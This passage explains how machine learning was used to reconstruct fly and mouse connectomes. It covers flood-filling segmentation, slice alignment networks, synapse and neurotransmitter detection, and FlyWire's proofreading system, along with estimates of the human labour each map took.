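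Januszewski and colleagues compared the two approaches on tissue from a zebra finch, a songbird. People had coloured in 33 training blocks containing about 131 million voxels, less than 0.03% of the full image volume. The test block was about 5 micrometres on each side and held about a millimetre of neurite, which people had traced as skeletons with 5,234 short links. GALA and CELIS, in the table below, are agglomeration programs that learn from examples.

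| Method | Correct links | Links with a split | Links in a merged object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinities and watershed | 87.7% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| The same, with GALA | 96.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| The same, with CELIS | 93.2% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Flood-filling network | 98.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Here, as in the toy example, agglomeration reduced splits but added merges, while the flood-filling network reduced both. But a millimetre is a short test, since a method that averaged one merge per millimetre would still have a 37% chance of making none. The team also used scores on the test block itself to choose the best saved version of its network and the best settings for the other methods, which probably made all of them look better than they were. Stronger evidence came in 2018, when the group tested an improved version on a million cubic micrometres of the same tissue. Jain and Januszewski describe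 the result as an order-of-magnitude gain in accuracy over earlier deep-learning methods.

The gain required much more computing. Segmenting the small test block took 4.6 quadrillion arithmetic operations, about 33 times as many as predicting the affinities. The network runs separately for each neuron in the window, usually two or three, and processes each voxel several times. Sheridan and colleagues later estimated that the difference was about a hundredfold, and that flood-filling a whole mouse brain on 1,000 graphics processors would take about 226 years. Running the network on coarser images first can speed up flood-filling about fivefold.

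Sheridan and colleagues' own method went back to predicting affinities. For each voxel, the network also had to predict the size, centre and orientation of the piece of cell around it, which it could not do from the nearest bit of membrane alone. In the zebra finch volume, their best version and the flood-filling network had almost the same variation of information, at 2.24 and 2.26. The flood-filling network had a longer expected run length, 16.7 micrometres against 13.5, because it made fewer merges. The comparison was not fully controlled, since Google had supplied a single finished segmentation and Sheridan's group could not tell how much tuning had gone into it.

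### Why a small error rate ruins a large map

If a method makes an average of r errors per millimetre, a neuron L millimetres long will have rL errors on average. If the errors occur independently, the chance that the neuron has none is e^(−rL), which falls exponentially as length increases.

The average neuron in the FlyWire map has about 1.07 millimetres of neurite (149 metres shared among 139,255 neurons). At one error per millimetre, about a third of neurons of that length would have no errors. A neuron with 10 millimetres of neurite would have ten errors on average, and about one in 22,000 would have none. For 90% of neurons to have no errors, the rate would have to be about one error per 10 millimetres for the fly neuron and one per 95 millimetres for the longer one. This is why the same software can reconstruct a fly neuron almost completely but leave a mouse axon in hundreds of pieces.

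Merges become a problem more abruptly. If neurons fuse at random, the merged groups stay small as long as the average neuron has fused with fewer than one other. Above that point the groups begin to join, and a single object can fill a large share of the volume. Longer neurons reach that point at a lower error rate. Januszewski and colleagues found that their network's advantage in avoiding merges was far greater in volumes much larger than their test block.

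Scores from small blocks are therefore a poor guide to performance on a whole brain. Sheridan and colleagues cut their zebra finch volume into cubes of increasing size and found that the ranking of the methods changed with cube size. Results on cubes up to 54 micrometres wide did not predict results on larger ones. The three test volumes of CREMI, another public benchmark, are together smaller than the smallest of these cubes.

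### Teaching a network to align the slices

As the networks improved on clean images, image defects caused a growing share of the errors. A single lost slice is usually harmless, and networks trained on blanked-out slices could often bridge gaps of several slices. Misalignment is harder to handle, because a thin axon may appear to stop at one slice and continue some distance to the side in the next, with a different axon in its place. Lee and colleagues noted in a 2019 review that the alignment of FAFB was excellent in most places and good enough for people, who can compensate for a small jump. The same jumps caused problems for automatic segmentation.

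Conventional alignment software searches for matching patches in neighbouring slices, then warps the images so that the patches line up. An operator often has to adjust its settings and delete false matches. In *Siamese Encoding and Alignment by Multiscale Learning with Self-Supervision*, Mitchell, Keselj and colleagues (2019) trained a network to do the whole job. The network first converts both slices into features at several levels of detail. Starting at the coarsest level, it estimates how far each part of one slice must move to match the other, shifts that slice, and refines the estimate at the next level.

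The network learned without being given correct answers, by minimising the difference between the two slices after alignment, with a penalty for shifts that varied sharply from one pixel to the next. The penalty kept the network from tearing the tissue to force a match, but also from closing real cracks. The team therefore added artificial cracks to the training images and removed the penalty along them. The network could then close a wide crack almost completely.

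They tested it on slices of mouse visual cortex that were out of place by as much as 250 pixels, or 8 micrometres. The average correlation between matching patches in neighbouring slices rose from 0.22 before alignment to 0.55, compared with 0.53 for conventional software with human corrections. In the worst 1% of patches, the conventional result was better, with correlations up to 0.23 compared with 0.15. The main advantages were speed and less manual work. Solving the same matching problem from scratch for every pair of slices took 10 to 100 times as long as running the trained network.

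### Segmenting FAFB

In August 2019 a team from Google, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and Cambridge University released an automatic segmentation of FAFB. The team ran flood-filling networks on thousands of Google's own processors to trace neurons through more than 40 trillion pixels (Li and Maitin-Shepard, 2019, *An Interactive, Automated 3D Reconstruction of a Fly Brain*).

The networks did well except where the alignment was poor or several slices in a row were missing. To deal with the poor alignment, the team realigned the images locally as the network traced each neuron. According to the notes to the data, *Released datasets and visualizations in Neuroglancer*, software compared patches of neighbouring slices to find the shift at which they matched best. This step did not use a trained network. For the missing slices, the team trained a network to generate plausible images.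 These contained no new information about the tissue, but they gave the flood-filling network something continuous to follow, and it crossed the gaps much more reliably.

The segmentation made hand tracing faster, because tracers could join large ready-made pieces instead of clicking through every slice. Sheridan and colleagues cite the team's full paper as showing that tracing time fell by a factor of 5.4 to 11.6. The segmentation was not a connectome, since it had no synapses and nobody had proofread it.

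That is among the most direct measurements of what machine learning contributed, because the images were the same with and without the segmentation. A typical FAFB neuron took 11 hours to trace by hand, and the same speedup would cut that to between one and two hours. The whole brain would have taken 600 to 1,100 person-years by hand, and would take roughly 50 to 200 with the segmentation. Both estimates assume that the speedup would be the same across the brain, and that the tracers in the test did the same work as those who took 11 hours, including marking synapses.

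Sheridan and colleagues give a much lower figure for tracing the whole brain by hand, about 125 years for 100,000 neurons. The difference seems to come from how a year is defined. At 11 hours per neuron, 100,000 neurons take 1.1 million hours, which is 125 years of work around the clock or 550 person-years of 2,000 hours each.

FlyWire's developers realigned the FAFB images and segmented them again before proofreading began, instead of building on this segmentation, as Dorkenwald and colleagues describe.

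### The hemibrain

In January 2020, Janelia and Google released the hemibrain, the first large connectome built from an automatic segmentation. It covers about 36% of the synapse-rich tissue in a female fly's brain and contains about 20 million synapses and about 25,000 neurons, some of which are cut off at the edge of the volume.

Janelia chose focused ion beam milling for the images. The method is expensive, but the institute expected it to be the cheapest overall because it would reduce human correction, according to the 2019 review by Lee and colleagues. The team cut the brain into slabs 20 micrometres thick with a heated diamond knife, which destroyed only about 30 nanometres of tissue between slabs, and imaged 13 of them on two microscopes. Janelia's engineers had sped up the microscopes more than tenfold and made them reliable enough to run for years. The microscopes therefore contributed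 to the accuracy of the segmentation, as did the networks.

The team trained the flood-filling networks on about 5 billion labelled voxels from two of the slabs. The networks at first performed poorly on the other slabs, which looked slightly different. Instead of labelling more tissue, the team trained another network to alter the images of these slabs, while preserving their fine structure, until a competing network could no longer distinguish them from images of the training slabs.

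The hemibrain team next had to decide how aggressively to agglomerate. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* reports that before agglomeration, the expected run length was 163 micrometres and only 0.25% of the neurite length lay in pieces with a merge error. Agglomeration raised the run length to 585 micrometres, but it also raised the share of length in such pieces to 27.6%. Earlier projects had avoided merge errors, but this team accepted them because its new proofreading software made them quick to repair. The best threshold therefore depends on the proofreaders' tools, and a segmentation with more merge errors can take less work to finish.

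Proofreaders removed the large merges first and then joined the biggest remaining pieces until the main shape of each neuron was clear. They spent the rest of the time attaching small fragments, starting with those that would change the connections most. Januszewski and Jain (2020) add in *Releasing the Drosophila Hemibrain Connectome* that the team used the corrections to retrain the networks, which then produced a more accurate segmentation.

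Proofreading took more than 50 person-years over about two calendar years. At 2,000 hours per person-year, that is at least 100,000 hours, or about 4 hours per neuron. Januszewski and Jain give a higher total, "hundreds of thousands" of hours, or at least 8 hours per neuron. They also say that earlier segmentation methods would have needed tens of millions of hours of correction, and call the difference a hundredfold improvement. But even 10 million hours would be 400 hours per neuron, about 36 times as long as tracing a FAFB neuron by hand. People would have traced the neurons from scratch instead of correcting such a segmentation, so the hundredfold figure does not measure the gain over hand tracing.

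Four hours is less than a threefold improvement on the 11 hours for hand tracing in FAFB, and 8 hours is hardly an improvement. The comparison is rough because the FAFB figure comes from two kinds of neuron and the hemibrain contains thousands. The hemibrain map was also incomplete. In the best-covered region, 85% of the receiving sites had proofread neurons on both sides of the synapse, but in the worst of the regions mostly inside the volume, only 16% did. The later connectome of the male fly's brain and nerve cord also used ion beam imaging and flood-filling networks, but its 166,691 neurons took an estimated 44 person-years, or about 32 minutes each.

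## Finding synapses automatically, 2010s to 2026

A segmentation shows the shape of each neuron but not which neurons it connects to, and contact between two neurons is poor evidence of a connection. Buhmann, Sheridan and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Detection of Synaptic Partners in a Whole-Brain Drosophila EM Dataset*, tried to predict connections in two regions of the fly brain from the area of contact alone, and were right for only 39% of neuron pairs in one region and 69% in the other. For FAFB, automatic segmentation had made tracing faster, but people were still marking synapses by hand, so locating them had become a bottleneck.

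### What a synapse looks like

Most synapses in mouse cortex join one sender to one receiver. Turner, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Partner Assignment Using Attentional Voxel Association Networks*, list the features experts look for. The sending side is usually a swelling on a thin axon, with small round vesicles near the membrane. The receiving side, most often a spine, lies across a narrow gap, the synaptic cleft. It has a dense plate of proteins that looks darker or lighter depending on the type of synapse and the quality of the staining.

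In a fly, several receivers share one sending site, which contains a dense structure called a T-bar. The hemibrain contains 9.5 million detected T-bars and 64 million receiving sites, an average of 6.7 per T-bar, according to *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. T-bars are easier to detect than receiving sites because they are more distinct and usually sit in thicker neurites. The program must also identify which of the thin neurites crowded around each T-bar are receivers, and each error adds or removes a synapse.

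### Mouse cortex: find the cleft, then the partners

*Fully-Automatic Synapse Prediction and Validation on a Large Data Set* traces machine learning for synapse detection to *Automated Detection and Segmentation of Synaptic Contacts*, by Kreshuk, Straehle and colleagues (2011). Their program used hand-chosen image features. In a test on 111 synapses in mammalian cortex, it found 92% of them (its recall), and 89% of its detections were real (its precision). Three human experts made errors at a similar rate.

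In *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* (2017), Staffler, Berning and colleagues classified each border between two neurites in a segmentation of mouse cortex as synaptic or not. They reported 97% precision and recall for detecting whether two neurons were connected at all, which is easier than counting the synapses they share.

MICrONS used the method of Turner and colleagues, which has two networks:

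1. The first network estimates whether each voxel lies in a synaptic cleft.
2. The program groups neighbouring cleft voxels into objects. MICrONS discarded any object smaller than 40 voxels.
3. The second network takes a small window of the image around one cleft, together with a mask marking that cleft. The mask is necessary because the window may contain other synapses.
4. This network produces two new masks, one covering the sending neuron and one the receiving neuron. The program compares them with the segmented cells that touch the cleft and picks the best match for each.

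Choosing a synapse's partners proved easier than detecting its cleft. Turner and colleagues tested the second network on 163 synapses in mouse cortex, and it got them all right. An earlier method scored 97.5%, but the test was too small for that difference to be meaningful. They then tested the network on harder cases, 81 synapses on which two methods had disagreed and 81 that the cleft detector had missed, and it made three mistakes. Most errors in the complete system came from the cleft detector. People had missed synapses too, and reviewing the detectors' apparent mistakes added 15 real synapses to the test set.

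### Flies: find the receiver, then the sender

For the hemibrain, the program found T-bars first and then classified the neurites around each one. For FAFB, Buhmann and colleagues started from the receiving side of the synapse instead, so their program didn't have to determine how many receivers a T-bar had.

They trained their U-Nets on pairs of points that people had placed, one on each side of a synapse. For every voxel, the networks output a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the voxel is to lie in a small sphere around a receiving site, and a three-dimensional vector pointing from that voxel to the sending site.

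The program keeps the voxels with high scores and groups those that touch. It adds up the scores in each group and discards groups with a low total. In each remaining group it picks the voxel deepest inside, t, as the receiving site, and follows the arrow d(t) to the sending site:

s = t + d(t)

If the arrow at a receiving site points 90 nanometres left and 40 up, for example, the program places the sending site there. It then looks up which segmented neuron contains each end. When proofreaders correct the segmentation, only this lookup has to be repeated, not the detection. Each receiving site gets only one arrow, so the method is poorly suited to the rare synapses where several neurons send to the same site.

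Receiving sites are so small that about 65% of randomly chosen training blocks contained none. In the other blocks, only about one voxel in 4,000 belonged to a receiving site, so a network could have scored well by marking nothing. The team skipped most of the empty blocks and weighted errors on receiving voxels about 1,400 times as heavily as other errors.

Running the finished networks on FAFB took three days on 80 graphics processors and produced 244 million candidate synapses. For the FlyWire connectome, Dorkenwald and colleagues removed duplicates and any candidate with an end outside every segment. They also used a separate network's map of clefts to remove candidates with little sign of a cleft. About 130 million remained, with 93.7% of sending sites and 44.7% of receiving sites on proofread neurons. If the two rates are independent, about 54 million synapses should have both ends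 on proofread neurons, which is close to the figure of more than 50 million usually quoted for the connectome.

### How accurate the detectors are

The F-score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. In the table, the F-scores for the two cortex tests are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Tissue | Synapses in test set | Precision | Recall | F-score |
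|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammalian cortex, 2011 | 111 | 89% | 92% | 0.90 |
| Mouse cortex, MICrONS | 8,611 | 96% | 89% | 0.92 |
| FAFB, calyx | about 60,000 | – | – | 0.73 |
| FAFB, lateral horn | about 25,000 | – | – | 0.68 |
| FAFB, ellipsoid body | about 60,000 | – | – | 0.66 |
| FAFB, protocerebral bridge | about 15,000 | – | – | 0.59 |

The fly test is stricter because a detection counts only if both neurons are identified correctly, while the MICrONS figures measure only detection of the cleft. Bae and colleagues measured partner assignment separately and found it 98% accurate on 191 synapses held out of training. Including those errors would lower the MICrONS F-score only to about 0.91, so most of the gap between mouse and fly would remain.

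Some of the gap comes from the training data. All 1,965 training and validation synapses came from three blocks of the calyx, part of the fly's learning centre, and the program scores lower in regions farther away. The images are also ambiguous. Two people independently marked the synapses in three small cubes, and their agreement gave F-scores of 0.79, 0.83 and 0.73. The program scored 0.70, 0.73 and 0.73 on the same cubes, so it did as well as a second person in one of them.

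### Marking synapses by hand

Buhmann and colleagues estimated that marking 250 million synapses in FAFB by hand, at five seconds each, would take 40 years of work around the clock, or 174 person-years.

| Synapses to mark | Number | Person-years at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome, both neurons proofread | about 50 million | 35 |
| FAFB, after FlyWire's filtering | about 130 million | 90 |
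| FAFB, estimated total | 250 million | 174 |
| MICrONS | 524 million | 364 |

Marking even the smallest of these sets would have taken about as long as FlyWire's 33 person-years of proofreading, doubling the human labour.

Five seconds per synapse is an assumption, and probably a low one. The longest excitatory axon in MICrONS has 2,483 output synapses along 18.9 millimetres, or about 131 per millimetre. If that density is typical, the webKnossos developers, who took 4.1 hours per millimetre, spent nearly two minutes per synapse. MICrONS would take about 8,000 person-years at that speed. But their time included tracing the receivers, much of which a segmentation makes unnecessary, so marking the synapses alone would take between 364 and 8,000 person-years.

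### Living with unchecked synapses

Checking a detected synapse is quicker than marking one from scratch, but checking all of FlyWire's 130 million once would still take 18 person-years at one second each, and it would not reveal the synapses that the detector had missed. FlyWire's proofreaders corrected the neurons but not the synapses. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) had a person review 4,306 detected sending sites, equivalent to about one for every 30,000 synapses in the filtered set.

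Analysts mostly compensate for false detections by ignoring weak connections. Suppose false detections are scattered at random, averaging one for every two pairs of neighbouring neurons. About 39% of unconnected pairs would then appear to share at least one synapse, but only about one pair in 6,000 would appear to share five or more. A threshold of five also removes some real connections. If the detector finds 70% of synapses, a connection with ten real synapses has a 95% chance of reaching the threshold, but a connection with exactly five has only a 17% chance.

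The threshold worked well for the neurons on which Buhmann and colleagues tested it. When they counted two neurons as connected only if they shared at least five synapses, the automatic detections were right about whether neurons were connected for 96% of pairs in the calyx and 92% in the lateral horn, a region that processes smells. The F-scores for detecting individual synapses in those regions were only 0.73 and 0.68.

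Dorkenwald and colleagues call the choice of a threshold of five synapses "reasonable but arbitrary", since the distribution of synapse counts has no natural gap between real and false connections. They report that broad statistics of the network, such as how often two neurons connect in both directions, hardly depend on the threshold. Results about a particular weak connection can depend on it entirely. The output of simulations that set the strength of a connection from its synapse count can too, because a threshold does not correct the counts that pass it.

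A threshold also relies on errors being scattered. If the detector regularly fails on one type of neuron, even that type's strong connections can fall below the threshold. FlyWire's original synapses are least reliable for sensory neurons, which carry signals into the brain. The detector also has trouble with synapses from one axon onto another, which Eckstein and colleagues put at 22% of the connections in their FAFB sample.

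### Better detectors and checking tools

In 2025, *New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* addressed these systematic failures with the "Princeton synapses", a new set of detections for all of FAFB. The team traced the failures to axon-to-axon synapses, complex synapses with many partners, and neurons whose interiors look dark in the images, all of which had too few training examples. It trained new networks, adding examples over several rounds. F-scores rose by as much as 0.23 in difficult areas, including photoreceptors and the sensory neurons of Johnston's organ in the antenna, but stayed about the same in the calyx and lateral horn.

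The effect on a whole-brain analysis was much smaller. Predicting a neuron's type from its connections alone gave an F-score of 0.93 with the new synapses and 0.91 with the old ones, so sorting neurons into types was already fairly robust to bad detections. There is more reason to repeat studies of how light or sound enters the brain. Thresholds are still used despite better detection. *Anti-diuretic hormone ITP signals via a guanylate cyclase receptor*, a study of hormone-producing neurons, used updated FlyWire synapses and required at least five synapses per connection.

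Other work has tried to make detectors easier to use on different animals. *Towards Generalized Synapse Detection Across Invertebrate Species* (2025) introduced SimpSyn, a single network that marks spheres around both sending and receiving sites and needs only point labels for training. The paper's benchmark has 16 image volumes from adult flies, fly larvae and a tiny wasp, which makes it a much broader test than three blocks from one part of one brain.

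People can still check the synapses that matter most to a study. *SynAnno*, by Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues, describes a tool that divides a chosen neuron into sections and leads the user along its branches from the cell body. The user sees a grid of detected synapses and marks any that look wrong or doubtful, then on later screens records the type of error, redraws the synapse or swaps its sender and receiver. After each section, the user also looks for synapses that the detector missed.

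In a small test with seven experts, SynAnno's developers report faster checking with fewer errors. At five seconds per synapse, checking the 2,483 outputs of that long MICrONS axon would take about three and a half hours, which is practical for a few dozen neurons but not for a whole map.

### Predicting the neurotransmitter

Locating a synapse does not establish whether it is excitatory or inhibitory, which depends largely on the neurotransmitter, the chemical that the sending neuron releases. Experts can often tell the two types apart in EM images of mammalian brains by the shape of the vesicles or the thickness of the two membranes, but they cannot do so reliably in flies.

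Eckstein and colleagues trained a network to predict which transmitter a synapse releases from the image around it. They collected fly cell types whose transmitter was known from genetic or antibody experiments and found the same cells in FAFB by their shape. This gave them 3,025 neurons with 211,564 sending sites. The network took a cube of the image 640 nanometres wide around each site and classified it as one of six transmitters: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. The team kept all of a neuron's synapses in the same part of the data split, so the network could not score well by matching test synapses to neurons in its training set.

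The network predicted the correct transmitter at 87% of 40,104 sending sites from 185 neurons not used in training. Assigning each neuron the transmitter predicted at most of its sites gave the correct result for 94% of neurons. In a broader comparison, the predictions matched published results for 91% of 624 cell types.

Each neuron in that test had more than 30 sending sites. If every site had an independent 87% chance of being right, the majority vote would be wrong for fewer than one neuron in a million, but it was wrong for 6%. The errors must therefore cluster in particular neurons, as they do in synapse detection. The network wrongly assigned dopamine to Kenyon cells, which release acetylcholine, and serotonin to many sensory neurons. It identified only 33% of known serotonin cell types in FlyWire, probably because it had seen few examples. Matching neurons on the left and right sides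 of the brain received different predictions in only 2.5% of cases, but this comparison would miss systematic errors, which would appear on both sides.

To find out which features the network used, the team trained a second network to alter real images until the first predicted a different transmitter. Comparing the original and altered images showed, for example, that acetylcholine synapses have brighter clefts and that glutamate vesicles are slightly larger than GABA vesicles. A simple classifier using three such features scored only 52% at separating those three transmitters, so the first network must also rely on features that nobody has identified.

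Some studies discard uncertain predictions. *Aminergic and peptidergic modulation of insulin-producing cells in Drosophila* labels a neuron's transmitter "unknown" if its score is below 0.62. Such a cutoff cannot identify transmitters outside the six, such as histamine, or the roughly 53 neuropeptides that fly neurons can also release. The method also assigns only one transmitter to each neuron, though some neurons release more than one.

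Even a correct prediction of a neuron's transmitter may not reveal whether its synapses excite or inhibit. Acetylcholine generally excites fly neurons and GABA inhibits them, but glutamate can do either, depending on the receiving cell's receptors. Eckstein and colleagues calculated from gene-activity data that about 80% of neurons in the central brain make RNA for both an inhibitory glutamate receptor and at least one excitatory one.

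## Proofreading the whole fly brain, 2019 to 2026

Even a correctly detected synapse is assigned to the wrong neuron if the segmentation around it is wrong. Correcting a whole fly brain takes more people than most laboratories employ, so researchers at Princeton University built FlyWire, a website where hundreds of people can edit one segmentation at the same time. Proofreading began in 2019, according to FlyWire's site.

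FAFB's images were harder to work with than the hemibrain's because their voxels are 40 nanometres deep, compared with 8, and the slices have more defects. Dorkenwald and colleagues realigned the images with a trained network, then segmented them with the older affinity method.

### Storing neurons as links

*CAVE* (Dorkenwald, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) describes the editing system that FlyWire uses instead of storing a cell number for every voxel. If each voxel stored its cell's number, fixing a large merge error would mean renumbering millions of voxels and updating thousands of synapses, and two people working in the same region could overwrite each other's changes.

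The system groups the voxels into small fragments called supervoxels and keeps a list of links between those that belong together. A neuron is a set of supervoxels connected by a chain of links. Adding a link joins two pieces of neuron, and removing links separates them.

MICrONS, which uses the same system, has 112 billion supervoxels, far too many to search after every click. The system therefore divides the volume into small boxes, called chunks, and records which supervoxels are connected inside each one. Eight neighbouring chunks form a larger box, eight of those form a still larger one, and so on until a single box holds the whole volume. At each level, the system stores one entry for every connected piece in a box. The entry at the top, called the root, identifies the neuron.

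An edit affects only the boxes that contain it. A volume 1,024 chunks wide in every direction would have about a billion chunks, but a link inside one chunk would lie in only 11 boxes, one at each level. Editing therefore slows down very little as volumes grow. On MICrONS the server typically took 4.1 seconds to join two pieces and 5.8 seconds to cut one, only about 1.6 times as long as on FlyWire, though the MICrONS volume is 67 times as large.

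Each synapse is tied to the supervoxels at its two ends, so it moves with them when someone edits the neuron. The system also records every edit, which lets researchers retrieve the map as it stood on any date. Laboratories could therefore publish results from finished neurons while other people were still correcting the rest.

### Correcting one merge error

Suppose a proofreader rotates a neuron and finds a branch that turns sharply and leads to a second cell body. The images show two neurons, X and Y, with a faint patch of membrane between them. Six supervoxels, *a* to *f*, lie in a row across the membrane, each linked to the next. The first three belong to X and the last three to Y. The correct links each have a strength of 0.9. The false link between *c* and *d* has a strength of 0.7, and a second false link, where *b* touches *e*, has a strength of 0.3.

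The proofreader marks points on both sides of the fault. The software then finds the set of links with the lowest total strength whose removal leaves no path from one side to the other. If the proofreader marks only *a* and *f*, the software would remove the link between *a* and *b*, which has a strength of 0.9, instead of the two false links, which have a total strength of 1.0. This would cut a small piece off the end of X and leave the two neurons fused.

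Marking *a* and *c* on one side and *d* and *f* on the other solves the problem. Before looking for a cut, the software connects the points on each side through the supervoxels between them. This keeps *a*, *b* and *c* together and *d*, *e* and *f* together, so the only possible cut removes both false links. Without this step, proofreaders needed many points to separate a complicated merge. They may still have to make several cuts if two neurons are fused in several places.

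After the cut, X and Y have separate roots, and each keeps the synapses on its own supervoxels. The proofreader repairs a split error by drawing a line from one piece to the other.

### Who did the work

At first, most of FlyWire's proofreaders were fly researchers correcting the neurons they wanted to study. People from more than 50 laboratories joined, and more than 200 contributors made over 100 edits each. Paid teams run from Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the remaining proofreading. These teams included staff at two companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and Ariadne in Switzerland.

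The proofreaders also included volunteers from Eyewire, an online game in which players reconstruct neurons from mouse retina and zebrafish hindbrain. FlyWire invited the game's top 100 players to test its tools. The players later wrote a visual guide to fly cell types and some of the add-on programs that other proofreaders used.

Newcomers practised on a full copy of the data and had to pass a test before they could edit the real map. Paid proofreaders practised on an average of more than 200 cells each, and the team checked test cells against reconstructions known to be correct.

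The paid teams began with every piece in the central brain that contained a nucleus, removing merge errors and extending the branches as far as they could. Next they took the remaining pieces in order of synapse count, down to 100 synapses. Finally they looked at smaller pieces that had at least one connection of 15 or more synapses.

Neurons took fewer edits each as the work went on. Eckstein and colleagues report that an early group of 27,706 neurons built between 2019 and 2022 took 1,366,543 edits, or about 49 each. The finished map of 139,255 neurons took 3,013,513 edits in total. If nobody edited the early group again, the other neurons averaged about 15 each. Size probably explains much of the difference. Neurons in the optic lobes, the fly's visual centres, average 0.69 millimetres of neurite, compared with 2.13 for neurons in the central brain, where the paid teams started.

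The last neurons also added little to the wiring diagram. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* compares the final map with an earlier version of 127,978 neurons, in which the central brain was finished and the optic lobes were about 80% complete. The final map has 9% more neurons, most of them photoreceptors, but only 3% more connections of at least five synapses.

To estimate the total labour, Dorkenwald and colleagues used 29,135 timed tasks from the early work on the central brain. Tasks with fewer than five edits took much longer per edit, presumably because the proofreader still had to look over the whole piece. The team therefore averaged the time per edit for all tasks with that for short ones, which gave 79 seconds. At that rate, three million edits take 33.1 person-years, which the team calls a rough estimate.

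### What counted as a finished neuron

Proofreaders counted a FlyWire neuron as finished when its backbone was correct. The backbone consists of the thicker branches, which contain stiff protein tubes called microtubules. Thin twigs without microtubules grow from it. Proofreaders added twigs only when they came across them or when a researcher wanted them, and anyone could still edit a neuron after it was marked complete.

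To test the result, expert proofreaders reviewed 826 randomly chosen neurons from the central brain. The team mixed these with 3,106 pieces it had flagged as suspicious, so that reviewers did not know which neurons were part of the test. The average F-score between the neurons before and after review, measured by volume, was 99.2%. But most of a neuron's volume is in its thick branches, so a neuron could score this well and still lack many twigs.

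Where the wiring diagram overlaps with the hemibrain, the two maps also largely agreed on the number of cells of each type and on the strong connections, even though they came from different flies. But both maps lack twigs, so they could miss the same weak connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that FlyWire detects nearly all connections of ten or more synapses.

The FAFB images were mirror-reversed, an error that proofreading could not fix. Three members of the consortium noticed that an asymmetric structure in the brain was on the wrong side, and the team then confirmed the reversal.

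### Two maps with the nerve cord

FlyWire's map ends at the neck, so it includes only part of each neuron that connects the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Two maps published in 2026 include both the brain and the nerve cord.

The first is BANC (Brain and Nerve Cord), made from one adult female and described in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 7,010 slices on tape, each 45 nanometres thick, and proofread the segmentation with FlyWire's methods and editing system. The 155 proofreaders who made at least 100 edits each did about 38.6 person-years of work over about 3.5 years.

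Sensory neurons usually have their cell bodies outside the brain and cord, so the team marked every neurite at 47 planes through the nerves and traced each one inwards. It also checked every neurite at two planes through the neck. The finished map has 150,841 neurons with a proofread backbone. Another 5,075 are "roughly proofread", meaning they are recognisable but may lack large branches, often because the images there are misaligned or missing.

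The other map covers the male central nervous system. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in *Cell* in September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. According to the 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the 29 proofreaders first attached loose cell bodies to their main branches, cut apart the large merges and traced the backbones. Then they worked through smaller fragments. For some of these, the software showed them two touching pieces, and they only had to decide whether to join them. Finally, they looked at whole neurons, often comparing several of the same type to find one with a missing or extra branch.

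The team working on the male fly tried to attach every fragment with at least 100 synaptic connections, and lowered that threshold to 50 in the central brain and one optic lobe. A program called AutoProof joined about 200,000 smaller fragments, saving an estimated 4 person-years of work. Even so, 84.6 million loose fragments remain. Most have very few synapses, but 5,329 have 100 or more.

### Hours per neuron

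| Map | Neurons | Person-years of proofreading | Time per neuron | Synapses with both neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (2020) | about 25,000 | more than 50 | about 4 hours | 16–85%, by region |
| FlyWire (2024) | 139,255 | 33 | 28 minutes | 42% |
| BANC (2026) | 155,916 | 38.6 | 30 minutes | 18% |
| Male (2026) | 166,691 | 44 | 32 minutes | 40% |

Proofreading time per neuron fell by a factor of more than eight between the hemibrain and FlyWire. The factor would be about half as large if both maps contained the same kinds of neuron. The hemibrain leaves out most of the optic lobes, while more than half of FlyWire's neurons are small cells inside them. FlyWire's proofreaders finished about 2.25 millimetres of neurite per hour (149 metres in 66,000 hours). At that speed, an average central-brain neuron would take 57 minutes, about a quarter of the hemibrain's 4 hours.

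Comparing the maps by volume gives almost the same answer. The hemibrain covers about 36% of the brain's synapse-rich tissue, so proofreading a whole brain at the same rate would have taken about 139 person-years, or 4.2 times as long as FlyWire took. The real reduction in labour was therefore probably about fourfold.

FlyWire used the poorer images, so better microscopes cannot explain that saving. Lower standards don't obviously explain it either, since Dorkenwald and colleagues found similar accuracy and similar shares of attached synapses in the two maps. They credit advances in computation, particularly the use of neural networks to align FAFB, with closing the gap between the two kinds of image.

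The male map supports this explanation, because it came from the same institute and used the same kind of imaging and segmentation as the hemibrain. At the hemibrain's rate, the brain alone would have taken about 139 person-years. The male team finished the brain and the nerve cord in 44 person-years, at least a threefold reduction in labor. However, nearly all the team's proofreaders had worked on earlier maps, so some of the gain came from practice.

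### Why the labour stopped falling

The time per neuron then stayed at about half an hour for the next two maps. This is weaker evidence of a plateau than it looks, because the three projects overlapped and used roughly the same generation of technology. BANC opened to outside researchers in July 2023, more than a year before FlyWire's main paper appeared.

The savings may also slow down. A better segmentation reduces the number of edits, but people still have to look at each neuron to find out whether it needs any. Spending ten minutes inspecting each neuron in FlyWire would take about 12 person-years, over a third of the total, even if nobody found an error.

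The remaining proofreading also yields less for the effort. Raising FlyWire's share of attached receiving sites from 44.7% to 50% would mean proofreading more than 700,000 additional fragments. The team behind the male fly connectome estimates that one person can process about 200 fragments a day. At that rate, the extra 5 or so percentage points would take 14 person-years, at 250 working days a year, and add over 40% to the labour. Dorkenwald and colleagues consider this out of reach for manual proofreading and expect further gains to come from better images, alignment and segmentation.

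The teams also stopped at different levels of completeness. BANC's proofreaders spent 30 minutes per neuron, almost the same as FlyWire's, but only 18% of the synapses in their map have an identified neuron on both sides, less than half FlyWire's share. On that measure, they were less productive than FlyWire's proofreaders.

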